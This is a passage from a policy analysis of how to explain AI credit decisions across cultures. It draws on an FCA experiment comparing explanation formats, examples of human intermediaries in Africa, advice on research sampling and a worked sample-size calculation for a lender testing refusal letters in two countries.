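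- The software had recorded a debt collection that did not appear in the applicant's profile.
- It had relied only on the applicant's debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000.
- It had failed to consider an income of £280,000.

Everyone saw the applicant's profile and one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the software, with sources and averages for past applicants, but did not identify which of it the software had used. The second gave only the factors used, with their importance and direction. The third combined features of both, and the fourth added the exact rule. The first four rows of the table show the percentage of correct judgements, and the last two show what people said about the explanation and themselves.

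| | All data | Factors used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| Wrong data | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Reliance on one factor | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Relevant income ignored | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62 | 74 | 75 | 78 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

People who saw all the data were the least likely to find the information sufficient, yet they made the best judgements overall. No format was best for every error. Listing only the factors the software used made people slightly better at spotting wrong data, perhaps because there was less to check, but worse at noticing that it had ignored something. A regulator that required one of these formats would also be choosing which errors people were more likely to miss.

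Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it and stopped asking whether it was sensible. The wording may have added to the problem, since FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) shows a rule that requires an applicant to have fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts. Rules are among the externalist explanations that Peters and Carman expect many people in collectivist cultures to prefer, so a lender that adopted them in India would need to check whether people there also stop asking if the rules are sensible.

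The study's two cases of faulty logic have a weakness. A refusal counted as wrong if it conflicted with the researchers' simplified prediction of who would miss a payment. Participants may just have felt that anyone earning £280,000 should get a credit card. The list of all the data also showed each applicant's income beside an average of £43,166, which would have made a very high income stand out.

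An outcome requirement would hold a lender to the same standard everywhere but let it use whichever format worked best for its applicants. Britain's Consumer Duty already takes this approach to financial communications, though it has no specific rule on explaining AI. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* gives firms examples of good and poor practice but does not require them to adopt every example.

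The FCA experiment needed 2,215 people for each explanation. A small lender could not afford a test that large, so a requirement would have to allow smaller tests or let lenders share results. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on approach to consumer understanding outcome* (2026), a law firm's summary, the regulator expects firms to test in proportion to their size and resources. Lenders could also make the test too easy by planting obvious errors, which is a reason for the regulator to choose the errors.

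Passing the test would not show that an explanation was faithful, so the law would have to require faithfulness separately, and someone with access to the model would have to check it.

Spotting an error also achieves little if nobody will correct it. Herders in Kenya told Effoduh that image software often labelled their cattle undernourished. The cattle were naturally lean local breeds, but the software's ideal weights resembled those of larger Western breeds. The herders suspected the software did not suit their animals but could not confirm this or send feedback. Singh and colleagues therefore call for explanations that people in rural India can "exercise" as well as understand.

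A global requirement should fix some of what an explanation contains as well as the outcome it must achieve. Every applicant should get the data on record, the reasons that actually produced the decision and a working route of appeal, and lenders should show that people can use them. Local testing can determine the wording, order, pictures, examples and number of layers.

### Explanations through a trusted intermediary

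Some applicants would benefit more from talking to a person than from any letter. Effoduh describes a women's health organisation in Tanzania that used AI to interpret ultrasound scans for women who could not easily reach a specialist. The software sometimes flagged a concern without giving a reason, or changed its assessment between scans, and some women became worried or distrustful. The organisation's staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the foreign developers for training. Some staff then explained the measurements in Swahili, described possible errors and told women when they needed a follow-up.

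Effoduh compares these explainers to griots, the West African storytellers who preserve a community's history and interpret it for others. A person can notice confusion, answer an unexpected question and help someone who cannot read. But the Tanzanian case is an anecdote, and Effoduh gives no measure of how much the women understood.

An intermediary can also lead people to trust a system without helping them understand it. Currency dealers in Nigeria who used an AI forecasting app wanted to know its developers' names so they could cite the developers' prestige when customers asked about the forecasts. That might have reassured the customers, but it would not have helped them spot a bad forecast. In Kenya, even the technicians who helped farmers use an app could not explain its output.

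A loan officer who explains a lending decision has a reason to defend it, and a respected neighbour who explains it would learn about the applicant's debts. Applicants should therefore be able to choose an independent helper, and should receive the written facts whether or not they use one. If a lender relies on intermediaries, it should test what applicants can do after the conversation, because an intermediary may understand the decision but explain it badly, as some health workers in Rajasthan did with medical advice.

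### Sampling and reporting

A global standard also depends on what researchers tell the people who write it. Peters and Carman recommend that researchers report participants' cultural backgrounds or add a "constraints on generality" statement, which says what population they studied and why they think the sample represents it or a wider one. They also recommend limiting claims with phrases such as "our participants" or "US users". Following this advice, a standards body could write that British participants caught more errors when they saw all the data, but not that consumers in general do.

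Careful wording prevents false confidence but adds no evidence about other countries. To gather that evidence, Peters and Carman suggest working with researchers and participants from different cultures. They also want journals to use a more diverse pool of reviewers, who might question an assumption that Western reviewers share.

Peters and Carman advise researchers to recruit through Prolific or LabintheWild, a website built to reach a wider range of participants, instead of Mechanical Turk. This would help only partly. Carroll and colleagues recruited 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia through Prolific, but used another service, Credamo, to recruit 205 in China. Any website would reach few people like the health workers in Uttar Pradesh, and Peters and Carman accept that researchers may need conventional recruitment to reach people without computers.

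### A lender's test in two countries

Suppose a lender wants to use the same refusal letter, translated, in countries A and B. It recruits people who have recently applied for loans, including some who needed help with the form. Each reads the file of an invented applicant who has $15,000 in savings, then a letter refusing her a loan because her savings are only $1,500. The letter lists her savings, income, age and time in her job. The lender asks each reader which of these items the applicant could get corrected.

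The answer is right or wrong, so differences in how people use rating scales matter less than in a satisfaction survey. People who do not know the answer can still guess, and a quarter of guesses will be right. If they all guess, a score of 70 per cent means that 60 per cent found the error, and a score of 60 per cent means that about 47 per cent did.

To plan the test, the lender decides that it wants to detect a difference as large as 70 per cent against 60 per cent. The number of people needed in each country is:

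n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the 0.65 to the average of the two success rates. Detecting a difference between 70 and 65 per cent would take almost four times as many people, about 1,380 per country. The lender also sets a minimum success rate before the test, say 60 per cent, because both countries can have equally low rates.

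Suppose the countries differ, and 70 per cent succeed in A but only 60 per cent in B. The true gap probably lies between 3 and 17 points, and B's true success rate between 55 and 65 per cent. The letter has passed in A, but the lender cannot be confident that it meets the minimum in B. Until the lender has a better letter, it should offer applicants in B extra help, such as a conversation with someone who can check their file.

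Before concluding that culture is the cause, the lender should check the translation, compare the two samples and ask people who chose the wrong factor what they thought the letter meant. Perhaps the word for "savings" in B's language suggests cash kept at home. The lender can then write a new version and randomly assign people in B to read either the old letter or the new one. Unlike a comparison between countries, random assignment can show whether the new letter caused an improvement.

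The lender should run the same experiment in A. If the new letter works better in both countries, both should get it. The lender has a good reason to use different formats only if the new letter helps in B but has no effect or does harm in A. Showing this requires a large sample. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two countries' gains would take about 714 people for each letter in each country, or nearly 2,900 in all.

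If 70 per cent of people succeed in both countries, the lender can use one format, although the true gap could still be almost 7 points in either direction. It should also repeat the test with other errors, such as a rule that ignores an important fact, because the FCA experiment found that the best format depended on the error. Some letters should contain no error, so that people who challenge every letter are not counted as successes. If only 45 per cent succeed in both countries, the lender needs a new letter for everybody.

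Equal averages can also hide a group that needs help. An average score of 70 per cent could mean 80 per cent among the two thirds of applicants who finished secondary school and 50 per cent among the rest. If the lender found this pattern in both A and B, it would do better to offer a simpler letter or a phone call to people with less schooling than to design a separate format for each country.
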